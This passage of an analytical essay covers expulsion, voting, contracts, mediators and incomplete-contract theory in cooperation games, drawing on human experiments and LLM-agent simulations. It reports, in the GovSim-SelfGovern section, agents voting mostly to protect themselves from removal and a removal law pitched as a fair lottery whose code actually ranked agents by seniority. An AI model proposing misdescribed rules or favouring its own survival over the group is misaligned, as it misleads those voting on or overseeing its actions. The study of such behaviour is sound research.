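Expulsion can also work as a threat. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let group members vote to expel one another. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of what the players had, and the groups were significantly more efficient than groups without the vote. In the 2004 working paper of the same title, Cinyabuguma and colleagues add that the groups expelled only their lowest contributors. Expulsion therefore looks better targeted than peer punishment in the cities where people often fined high contributors. One likely reason is that a single player with a grudge can impose a fine, while expulsion takes several votes. The comparison is loose, because the subjects were also different.

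Contributions fell sharply in the last period, when the group could no longer threaten to vote anyone out. Fehr and Gächter's payoffs illustrate why the threat is so strong before then. In their game, each member of a fully cooperating group of four earns 32 tokens a round, and someone playing alone earns 20. A free rider gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing once. If the group then expels her, she loses 12 in every remaining round, so she ends up worse off if two or more rounds remain. In the last round she keeps the 12 because there are no later rounds to exclude her from.

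If nobody contributes in the last round, membership is worth nothing in that round. Strictly selfish players could reason backward from there, as the o4-mini peasant did, and conclude that the threat of expulsion fails in every earlier round too. People evidently didn't reason this way, or they expected the others not to.

An expulsion vote that happens only once is a weaker threat than a repeated one. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, groups played 15 rounds and voted once, after round 5, on whether to expel members. In one version they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of that second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. This makes sense if players are selfish, because nobody can remove them in the ten rounds after the expulsion vote, so they have less reason to contribute without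 a further threat.

An unresponsive agent won't react to any of these threats, so the group has to remove it. Experimenters can do that by moving a player to another screen. Outside the laboratory, expelling someone from a group that provides a public good may achieve little. If three farmers expel the fourth from their flood-bank association, the bank still has a gap at his land, and he still benefits from whatever protection the others build. Expulsion suits a common-pool resource better, because an expelled member stops taking from it, provided the group can close the harbour to her.

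### Rules people voted for

A majority can decide to fine, confiscate or expel, but the minority may not accept the decision. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) studied this with 160 students in 40 groups of four. In four-minute rounds, the students moved figures around a screen to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The tokens grew back faster where they lay close together.

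The first three rounds had no rules. Then half the groups voted for a conservation rule, such as waiting 60 seconds before collecting or dividing the field into four private corners. The researchers imposed the same set of rules on the other half, so that both halves had equally good rules. In half the groups of each kind, members could also spend one token to take two away from someone else. The researchers withdrew this power for the final three rounds.

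Groups that had voted on their rule and could enforce it cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after they lost the power to enforce it. Groups with an imposed rule and fines cooperated least, and they cooperated even less after the fines ended. Where groups voted but could not enforce the result, the few members who disliked the winning rule pillaged the resource, and the others could not stop them.

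There were only ten groups of each kind, and the measure of rule-breaking is flawed for the 14 of the 40 groups that had the private-corners rule. DeCaro and colleagues treated whoever collected the most tokens in a corner as its owner, so a player who overran a neighbour's corner could count as obeying the rule while the neighbour counted as breaking it. They also tracked how long the tokens lasted, which doesn't depend on this definition. The average rose from about 165 seconds to 216 once the groups had rules, and the rise was largest in the groups that had both the vote and the fines.

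In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues later had 288 students build their own enforcement systems. Some groups began with fines and no way to talk, which led to abuse. Left to themselves, these groups tended to give up on enforcement or build cruder versions of it. When a facilitator prompted groups to discuss whether and why to use sanctions, they learned to coordinate their fines, and cooperation improved. The guidance came from what the researchers call restorative justice, which consists of hearing both sides, repairing relations and warning people before penalising them. Despite its name, it has little to do with returning goods.

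Hearings and warnings take time, but in the fishery restitution is useful only if it happens quickly. The group can therefore return the fish first and hold the hearing afterwards. If the owner turns out to have had a good reason, the others can give her a larger quota next season, which is possible only if the lake still has fish.

### Agents that write their own laws

So far the voters have chosen among remedies that somebody else designed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, the agents write their own remedies as short programs. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, tests each proposed program on a copy of the current situation and shows the voters a summary and the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically every round. A program can cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a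 member, and by default the simulation takes back everything an agent catches above its cap.

Earlier simulations left more to the agents' discretion. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), LLM agents also propose and vote on a shared rule for fishing, but the rule remains in ordinary language, and each agent decides for itself whether to punish anyone.

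In GovSim-SelfGovern, groups remove members mainly in response to scarcity, and a member can be removed without having broken a rule. Every agent needs 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, and drops out for good if it falls short. Rehm compared three levels of scarcity, using eight models with five runs each. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. Members the group removed on purpose did not count as starved.

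| Scarcity | Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Under duress, all five agents can still survive, but only if they save the early surplus and waste none of it. In the fatal version, the lake can't feed all five.

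The benefit under abundance is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons. The benefit also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five when it could make laws, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

In the fatal version, four agents need 28 units a round, which is exactly what the lake can supply, so removing one member early would let it support the rest. The agents proposed 118 laws whose preview named someone for immediate removal but passed only two, and Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck.

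That is partly right, but many of the rejected laws were poor ones. Ninety-one of the 118 laws would have removed at least two members, often including the law's own author. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, three of whom had voted for it. The remaining agent reached round 12, which was the only success in the bottom row of the table.

Letting one agent enact laws without a vote did not solve the problem either. Every removal law then took effect, but only 6 of the 40 runs succeeded. These dictators also passed fewer laws per run than the voters had, which makes the comparison less clean. Delay may explain some of the failures. All seven runs that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later, though healthier groups may have acted sooner. The pattern still fits the fishing arithmetic,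 since expulsion reduces what the group will take in future but doesn't replace what has already been taken.

Two other changes each raised the number of successes to 11 out of 40. With extended reasoning, the agents proposed and passed more removal laws, and all eleven successful groups got smaller. With a shared treasury of 100 units, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. At its final size, the lake falls 7 units a round short of what five agents need, so 100 units would cover the shortfall for more than 14 rounds. The agents still had to pass laws to pay the money out, and 29 groups failed despite having the treasury.

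### What the voters responded to

Rehm also took a removal law from one of the runs and had agents vote on versions of it in 2,400 separate ballots. When the preview showed a named agent losing its place at once, 8 percent voted yes, compared with 55 percent when the same removal would happen only if the stock later fell to a low level. Two-thirds of the agents who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. Voters were mostly protecting themselves. Naming the future victim of a delayed removal cut approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by about 6 if it was another agent.

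The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note telling them to put their own survival first reduced this to 2.5 percent, and a note about duty to the community raised it to 91 percent. Because the duty note also called removal laws a virtue and promised a reward for sacrifice, the 91 percent figure shows how far a prompt can push the vote rather than how public-spirited the agents were.

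In some ballots on removing another agent, the agents were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, and approval fell from 50 to about 22 percent. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only 10 points. So these agents cared whether the agent being removed had done something wrong, at least when the rules told them to. They might still act against a real offender, as the agents in *Restitution Over Deterrence* did when they voted to sanction one.

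### What the remedies need

The group must know who overfished before it can take back the catch or expel her. GovSim announces every catch, but people on a real lake may notice a shrinking stock long before they find out who is responsible. If they punish the wrong person, whether the accusers gain depends on where the seized fish go. Suppose all five agents take 10 tonnes each from a full lake of 100, which leaves 50. If the group seizes one honest agent's catch and returns it to the lake, the stock rises to 60, but it would have refilled to 100 anyway, so nobody gains from the false charge. If the four accusers shared the fish instead, each would get 2.5 tonnes. Returning seized goods to the stock removes that motive for lying, but not the motive of Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents, who gained from getting rid of any competitor.

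Restitution also requires that what was taken still be useful when it is returned. In a simulation, restitution means adding 55 to a number. On a real lake, the fish in the fourth owner's boat are dead and won't breed, so the best she can do is pay for restocking. Money, unspent computing time and water held in a tank can all be returned. When the loss can't be reversed, as with a felled forest or a leaked secret, the group has to rely on preventing the act.

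A majority could also misuse the rule. In the fishery example, four honest agents face one outsider. If three of the five worked together against honest agents, the same rule would let them seize those agents' catches and expel them one by one. Requiring a unanimous vote would prevent that, but it would also let a lone offender veto the decision against her. Some methods of counting votes limit the influence of a single extreme voter, but they would not stop three who vote together.

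Even an honest majority can approve something it hasn't understood. The law that removed four agents at once was described as a fair lottery, but its code sorted the agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the agents the law would remove, not the code.

Finally, someone must be able to carry out the decision. A simulation does this automatically, but the three boat owners would have to get the fish off the fourth owner's boat or keep the boat in harbour. If they can do either, they could probably also have closed the harbour gate at 10 tonnes, which would have prevented the breach without a vote or a need to identify a suspect. But restitution lets the owners look at what happened before they decide, so someone who exceeded her quota for a good reason can keep her fish, as long as the others can reach a decision before the rest of the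 stock breeds.

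## Repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts

Even if the lake's owners cannot fine, confiscate or expel, each can still make her own cooperation depend on what the others do. Game theory has four standard ways to arrange this. Players can meet the same partners again, learn how new partners behaved before, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that moves money between them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares all four using LLM agents. A player can still defect under any of them, so all four are incentive rules.

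### What each device adds

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does.

Repetition gives the other player a chance to retaliate. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, and both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now earns 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

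2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The defector gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so **cooperation can last if the players expect at least one more round on average**. They also must not know which round is the last, because if they did, the o4-mini peasant's backward induction would be correct in this game.

When players change partners every round, a player can't retaliate against a defector she won't meet again, but reputation lets the defector's next partner do it for her. One rule that works labels everyone "good" at the start. A player becomes "bad" by defecting when all her partners were good, and players cooperate only if everyone present is good. Defecting against a bad partner doesn't make a player bad, so a list of her past actions isn't enough to judge her. If Ann defected against Ben last round, her next partner can't tell whether she cheated him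 or punished him without knowing what Ben had done before.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. In this game, it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If her partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by defecting herself. If her partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for her, as she would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than defecting, and it is better if her partner delegates too.

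A contract changes the payoffs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives an example in which two players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| You defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| You cooperate, with contract | 2 | 1.5 |
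| You defect, with contract | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now gives a higher payoff in both columns. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The players also want to sign, because they expect 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. Unlike peer punishment, these payments don't change the players' total payoff.

Tewolde and colleagues leave out ordinary conversation because, in a one-shot dilemma, defecting still gives a player a higher payoff whatever anyone has promised. Ostrom's laboratory groups did far better when they could talk, but they played many rounds.

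### One theorem for all four

Let s* be a Nash equilibrium of a game, such as mutual defection, and let a be a set of actions, one for each player, that everybody prefers to it:

u_i(a) > u_i(s*) for every player i.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four devices has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players receive the payoffs u(a). Such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any sequence of moves, so it can't depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. For both repetition and reputation, δ must be high enough, and for reputation, players must also see the whole history, including the records of their partners' partners.

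The proof has the same core in every case. Players do their part of a as long as everybody else does, and otherwise fall back on s*. The threat is credible because s* is already an equilibrium, so nobody gains by refusing to carry it out. For repetition, let M be the most a player can gain by departing once. She has no reason to depart if

M ≤ (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) · [u_i(a) − u_i(s*)].

In the prisoner's dilemma both M and the bracket equal 1, which gives δ ≥ 1/2 again.

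The theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible. Everybody defecting and rejecting any contract is also an equilibrium. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) proves that when players see a partner's past actions, universal defection remains an equilibrium even if a small share of the population is committed to other strategies. A few determined cooperators therefore may not be enough to move a group away from universal defection.

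### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested the devices on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every combination of models three times in every game, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price takes business from the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. The last column of the table gives the lowest δ at which permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation, calculated from the payoffs as before.

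| Game | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | Best payoff from defecting alone | δ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Public good, three players | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (the partner) | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.63 |

The experiment used δ = 0.8, which was comfortably high enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. The models had access to only the last three rounds, but three rounds of retaliation are enough to make defection unprofitable. In the trust game, the hardest case, a partner who keeps the returns gains 10 and then loses 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 11.7.

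For the mediator and the contract, every agent first proposed one. The group then voted, and the agents played under the winning proposal. The next table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0 percent means that they earned what universal defection pays and 100 percent what full cooperation pays. (The figures for single games are calculated from average payoffs.)

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
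| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

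Without a device, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, had found free riding mainly in reasoning models. The instruction to maximise one's own points may explain part of the difference, since following it in a one-shot dilemma means defecting.

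Repetition worked well in two of the games but poorly in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. In a group of three, one model that defects hurts both of the others, and they can't retaliate without also hurting each other.

Cooperation was much rarer when partners changed, partly because the models used the records badly. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, which is reasonable. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation did little to help an agent. Giving the models information about their partners' partners, which the theorem requires, made things worse. So did raising δ, although a higher δ should make a good reputation more valuable. I read these results as a failure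 of the models to use reputation rather than as evidence against reputation systems in general, particularly since Tewolde and colleagues did not try systems that tell agents whom to regard as good.

Mediators and contracts did best. Often a single good proposal was enough, because the others recognised it and voted for it. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as not cooperating, whatever the others did. Mediators did less well than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was better, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

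Contracts can also leave a player worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everybody had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than each player gets when everybody cooperates. The margin of error on Claude's figure is wide (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The theorem assumes that players reject terms that leave them worse off, but real agents may accept them.

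### Selection for payoff

The last column of the table shows what happens if users move to whichever model earns more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares of the better earners grow over 1,000 steps. Without a device, cooperation almost disappeared, much as selfish strategies spread among the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, cooperation became nearly universal.

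In this calculation, the average payoff in the repeated public goods game rises from 1.17 to 1.50 as the models that cooperate badly lose their users. None of the models changed its behaviour, so the improvement comes entirely from changing which models play. This selection helps in a market where people drop agents that earn less, but it has no effect on an agent whose owner keeps running it whatever it earns.

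### Who writes the contract

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result for contracts than the general theorem. In their version, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If everyone can see what happens in the game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff.

This happens because the proposer keeps the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation produces 4 points in total, and the other player would get 1 without a contract. The proposer therefore offers terms that leave him with 1 and give her 3. Every extra point goes to her, so she wants the total as large as possible. The outcome is efficient but hardly fair. If two or more agents can make proposals, it may not be efficient either.

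Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error. In one of their five games, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning brings no reward. A contract in this game rewards an agent for each piece of waste it removes. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at all three group sizes, while agents that trained separately ended up defecting. In the more complex games, the agents first practised under random contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. With this training, they nearly always did at least as well as a single program that controlled all the agents.

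Two features of these experiments made the contracts easier to use than they would be elsewhere. The researchers designed the form of each contract, leaving the agents to choose only the size of the payment, and the simulation transferred payments automatically, so no agent could fail to pay. The veto was also relaxed while the agents were learning to accept contracts, because the program consulted only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. Unanimity is hard to reach even when no agent is determined to refuse. If each of seven agents independently accepts with a probability of 90 percent, all seven accept only 48 percent of the time, whereas two agents both accept 81 percent of the time.

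### Promises that need no signature

A promise to pay somebody does not need that person's signature. Each player could simply announce what she will pay the others if they cooperate, and nobody would have a veto. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this can fail even if all promises are binding and everybody knows all the payoffs. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2005.)

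In their example, two people can each supply one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then contributing is never worse than holding back, which seems to solve the problem.

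But the first player can do better by instead promising the second player slightly more than 1 for every unit that either of them contributes. The payment for his own unit just covers the 1 he loses by contributing alone. If she contributes a unit too, she has to pay him again, which cancels more than half of the 2 he promised her. She now has a good reason not to contribute, and he still has a reason to do so. She ends up with almost 3 and he gets almost nothing.

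The general test is what each player could secure if nobody else could make promises. Here each could secure 3, for a total of 6. Cooperation produces a total of only 4, so at least one player will always want to change her promise.

The result depends on the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues overstate it when they say that unilateral promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie give another prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which such promises can support cooperation. By the same test, promises can also support cooperation in CoopEval's version, which has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because a player who alone could make promises would secure 2, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation. It is enough for each player to promise to give the other 1 point if the one promising defects while the other cooperates.

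Promises of payment are more effective in groups of three or more. A player can commit herself to cooperating by promising each of the others a large sum if she defects. In a group of two, the other player can undo this by promising to give the money back. In a group of three, a player who wanted to undo it would have to refund both payments after receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves everybody at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same benefit by leaving a deposit with a third party.

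### When one agent never cooperates or never signs

All these results are about players who want a higher payoff. In CoopEval's three-player public good, each player has 1 unit, and every unit contributed returns 0.5 to each of the three. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If one player never contributes but the other two do, those two get 1 each and the non-contributor gets 2. If the other two also stop contributing, all three get 1. If only one of the two contributes, the contributor gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The two players' combined payoff is 2 in all three cases, down from 3 when everyone contributes, so no arrangement between them can make up the loss.

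| Device | What the third agent does | What each of the others gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | Defects every round | 1 |
| Reputation | Defects in every group it joins | 1 in groups with this agent, 1.5 in the rest |
| Mediator that needs everyone | Never delegates | 1 |
| Contract that needs everyone | Never signs | 1 |
| Contract under which each contributor collects 0.5 from every other player | Signs, then defects | 1.5, if it can pay |

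In the last row, the payments between the two contributors cancel, and each receives 0.5 from the defector. A contract can therefore compensate the contributors when a member signs and then defects, as long as that member has something to pay with. If any member refuses to sign, the contract does not take effect for anyone.

All four devices meet the definition of an equilibrium in this game, but under each of them one agent can still wipe out the entire gain from cooperation. **An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by departing alone, so it does not protect the group from an agent that departs anyway.** Some stricter definitions of equilibrium account for faulty players.

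On the lake, repetition would make matters worse, because boat owners who retaliate by overfishing destroy the stock they were trying to protect. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can retaliate and still earn 1 point a round indefinitely.

A selfish refuser is easier to deal with than an unresponsive one. Contributing costs it 0.5, so it will contribute if each of the other two promises it a little over 0.25 for doing so. The other two then end up with nearly 1.25 each, and the refuser gets just over 2. But because refusing to sign earns more than signing, the other two have a reason to hold out next time.

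Larger groups can sometimes gain from cooperating even if one member refuses. If each contributed unit returns a to every member, m contributors gain when m is greater than 1/a. With a at 0.5, two contributors are too few and three are enough. In the earlier public goods game with 10 dollars each, a binding contract would help the three fair-minded players who gave up because of one free rider. It would prevent any of them from withholding their contribution while the other two paid. They would want to sign because, by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each is better off if all three contribute than if nobody does.

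But a rule that still works when one member opts out also rewards the member who does. Suppose a mediator in this game contributes for everybody who delegates, provided that at least three of the four do. If all four delegate, each ends up with $20. Anyone who then withdraws gets $25 and leaves the others with $15, so every selfish player would like to be the one outside. If the mediator requires all four to delegate, a player who withdraws gets only $10 and has no reason to do so. But then a single agent that never delegates shuts the scheme down for everybody. The group has to decide whether it is more worried about a player who withdraws for gain or an agent that never delegates, usually without knowing which it has.

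Reputation limits the damage best when people meet in pairs, because a known defector can harm only one partner per round. This depends on others recognising the defector. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a prisoner's dilemma with random partners in which some players, called bad types, never cooperate. If players are anonymous and the number of bad types is sufficiently uncertain, cooperation is impossible in large groups. Intuitively, a selfish player can imitate a bad type, and one more bad type among an unknown number hardly changes what the others do.

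Even when players can identify one another, cooperation remains impossible in groups of size N if (1 − δ)√N grows without limit, where 1 − δ is the chance that play ends after each round. If a group becomes four times as large, that chance has to halve to keep (1 − δ)√N constant. Communities can avoid the problem by splitting into smaller groups, but their members then lose some of the gains from dealing with everyone else. Cooperation is also difficult in large groups without any bad types. According to *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), when many players see one another's actions only through noisy signals, repeated play should not be expected to achieve much more than a single round would.

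For public goods, it matters whether the group can punish or only reward. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that voluntary provision fails in large populations where some members never contribute, even if the group can pay only those who do. Provision becomes possible if the group can penalise those who don't contribute. The penalty won't change the behaviour of members who never contribute, but it can stop selfish members from copying them.

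## Rules that cannot cover every case

The contracts in the previous section relied on everyone seeing who had defected. But the lake's owners may see only the group's total output. Or they may agree on a quota for ordinary years and then have an unusual year. Economists have proved limits on what rules can achieve in both situations, and a 2026 paper extends the argument to AI agents.

### Sharing what a team produces

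Suppose the four owners run a hatchery together. Each hour of work produces young fish worth $12. Working for *a* hours costs an owner a²/2 dollars in fatigue and lost time, so each extra hour costs her about $1 more than the one before. The group does best if everyone works 12 hours. Each owner then receives $144 and, after subtracting $72 for her effort, is $72 better off.

But nobody can see how long the others work. If the owners split the income equally, each owner keeps only $3 of the $12 she produces an hour, so she stops after 3 hours. Each ends up only $31.50 better off.

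Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no sharing rule makes the best effort levels an equilibrium if a team divides its whole output among its members and pay can depend only on that output.

The short derivation compares two conditions. Let x be the output, v_i(a_i) the cost of agent i's effort, and s_i(x) her pay. The group does best when the last bit of effort produces exactly what it costs:

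∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i) for every agent i.

An agent who considers only her own pay stops when

s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i).

Both conditions can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1 for every agent, which means that each agent receives all of the last dollar. But the agents' shares of that dollar add up to one dollar, so this is impossible with more than one agent.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, which excludes bonuses for reaching a target. The full proof covers bonuses too. Suppose one member shirks a little and output falls by $1. Near the best effort levels, shirking saves her about $1 of effort, so her pay must fall by at least that much to deter her. Nobody knows who shirked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about $1. In a team of four, total pay would have to fall by about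 $4, but the team has only $1 less to share.

The theorem does not apply if the owners are willing to give output away, as in a bonus scheme Border describes. On the lake, each owner could get $144 if the hatchery produces fish worth $576, which takes 48 hours of work, and nothing if it produces less. If the others work 12 hours each, an owner who skips one hour loses her $144, so she works all 12.

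Someone outside the team then has to take the output when the team misses its target. Economists call this person a budget breaker, and UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives a venture capitalist as an example. Holmström concluded that firms with outside owners have an advantage over partnerships.

The scheme has several weaknesses:

- After a shortfall, the owners would rather tear up the rule and share what they have.
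- The budget breaker gains from failure. If one owner skips an hour, she collects $564, so she could profitably pay him $200 to skip it.
- Bad luck looks the same as shirking. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that such a harsh penalty doesn't work when the link between effort and output is uncertain.

It also works badly when one member does nothing. The other three can still reach the target by working 16 hours each, but each ends up only $16 better off, while the idle member collects $144 without working. With equal shares, each of the three would have been $22.50 better off. If two members are idle, the other two would each have to do $288 worth of work for a $144 bonus, so they stop working too.

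### One quota for good years and poor ones

A sharing rule fails in the hatchery because it cannot depend on effort, and rules also fail when they cannot depend on circumstances. An incomplete contract is an agreement that cannot distinguish between all the situations in which different conduct would be best.

One danger of incomplete contracts is hold-up, where one side invests first and the other then demands better terms because the money is already spent. In an experiment with people, an option contract that the parties could renegotiate raised investment. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this remedy with two LLM agents and found that it did not protect investment.

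Suppose the fish left in the lake after the harvest multiply by 2.5 in a good breeding year and by 1.5 in a poor one. The owners can take 60 tonnes from a full lake of 100 in a good year, because the remaining 40 will refill it. In a poor year they can take only about 33. They can tell from the spawning grounds which kind of year it is, but they can't prove it to the harbour master, so the quota has to be the same every year. A quota of 33 tonnes wastes 27 tonnes in each good year, while a quota of 60 shrinks the stock in each poor one. If the harbour master relied on the owners' reports instead, selfish owners would report a good year every time.

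Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They call each possible situation a state and group states into cells. The rules can differ between cells, but not between states in the same cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states. The good and poor years form such a cell.

The theorem needs a stronger assumption, which Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility. Let A*(ω) be the combinations of actions that produce the highest total payoff in state ω, and let NE(M, ω) be the equilibria among selfish agents under rules M. The assumption is that for every set of rules the designer could use, there are states with positive probability in which

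A*(ω) ∩ NE(M, ω) = ∅.

In those states, no best outcome is an equilibrium. The cooperation gap Δ(M) is the average difference between the highest possible total payoff, W*(ω), and the total in the best selfish equilibrium. The theorem is that **under strict incontractibility, the gap is greater than zero whatever the rules**. The proof is short:

1. Pick any set of rules. By assumption, there are states in which no best outcome is an equilibrium.
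2. In those states, every equilibrium produces less than W*(ω).
3. In all other states, an equilibrium produces at most W*(ω), because nothing can produce more.
4. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is positive with some probability, so its average is positive.

### How much the theorem proves

The proof is valid, but it assumes that every set of rules sometimes fails, and the theorem adds only that failing sometimes means losing something on average. The important question in practice is therefore when the assumption holds.

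An incontractible cell isn't enough to make it hold. Suppose an extra tonne of fish does $3 of damage to the other owners. It is worth $2 to the owner who catches it in an ordinary week and $5 in a festival week. She should leave it in the lake in an ordinary week and take it in a festival week, so no single action is best in both. Yet a fixed charge of $3 a tonne gets the right result each time, without anyone telling the harbour master which week it is. (The paper's main text requires the whole game to be identical throughout a cell, which would exclude this example. Its appendix requires only that the rule's payments be identical, which is closer to how real charges work.)

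Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption does hold in two kinds of strict social dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating. In one, an agent can defect without changing the evidence. She must then receive the same payment or fine whether she cooperates or defects, so it cannot influence her choice. In the other, the defector can be identified, but her gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the rules allow. The fourth boat owner's assets, for example, were too small to cover the fine that would have deterred her.

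The paper also claims a uniform lower bound, a minimum loss that applies to all possible rules. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A designer might have an endless series of rules with gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each above zero but with no minimum. The appendix supplies the missing step. Let γ be the smallest amount by which any outcome that isn't the best falls short of the best, in any state, and let p_min be the probability of the least likely state. Every set of rules fails in at least one state, and loses at least γ there, so

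Δ(M) ≥ p_min · γ.

This bound is correct if there are finitely many states and agents don't randomise. If agents do randomise, an equilibrium could produce the best outcome 99.9 percent of the time, and better rules could bring that figure ever closer to 100, so there would be no positive minimum loss. The bound can also be very small. For example, with 100 equally likely states and a smallest shortfall of 1 point, it guarantees an average loss of only a hundredth of a point.

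Huang and colleagues state some exceptions. The result doesn't apply if the rules can describe and verify everything relevant, or if they can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They also discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to forecast the payoffs, so a contract could refer to those instead. This requires, among other things, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, an assumption other economists have disputed. The preprint says that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss, while the ICML 2026 abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says no "common" one can. "Common" is safer, since the paper proves the assumption only for particular classes of rules.

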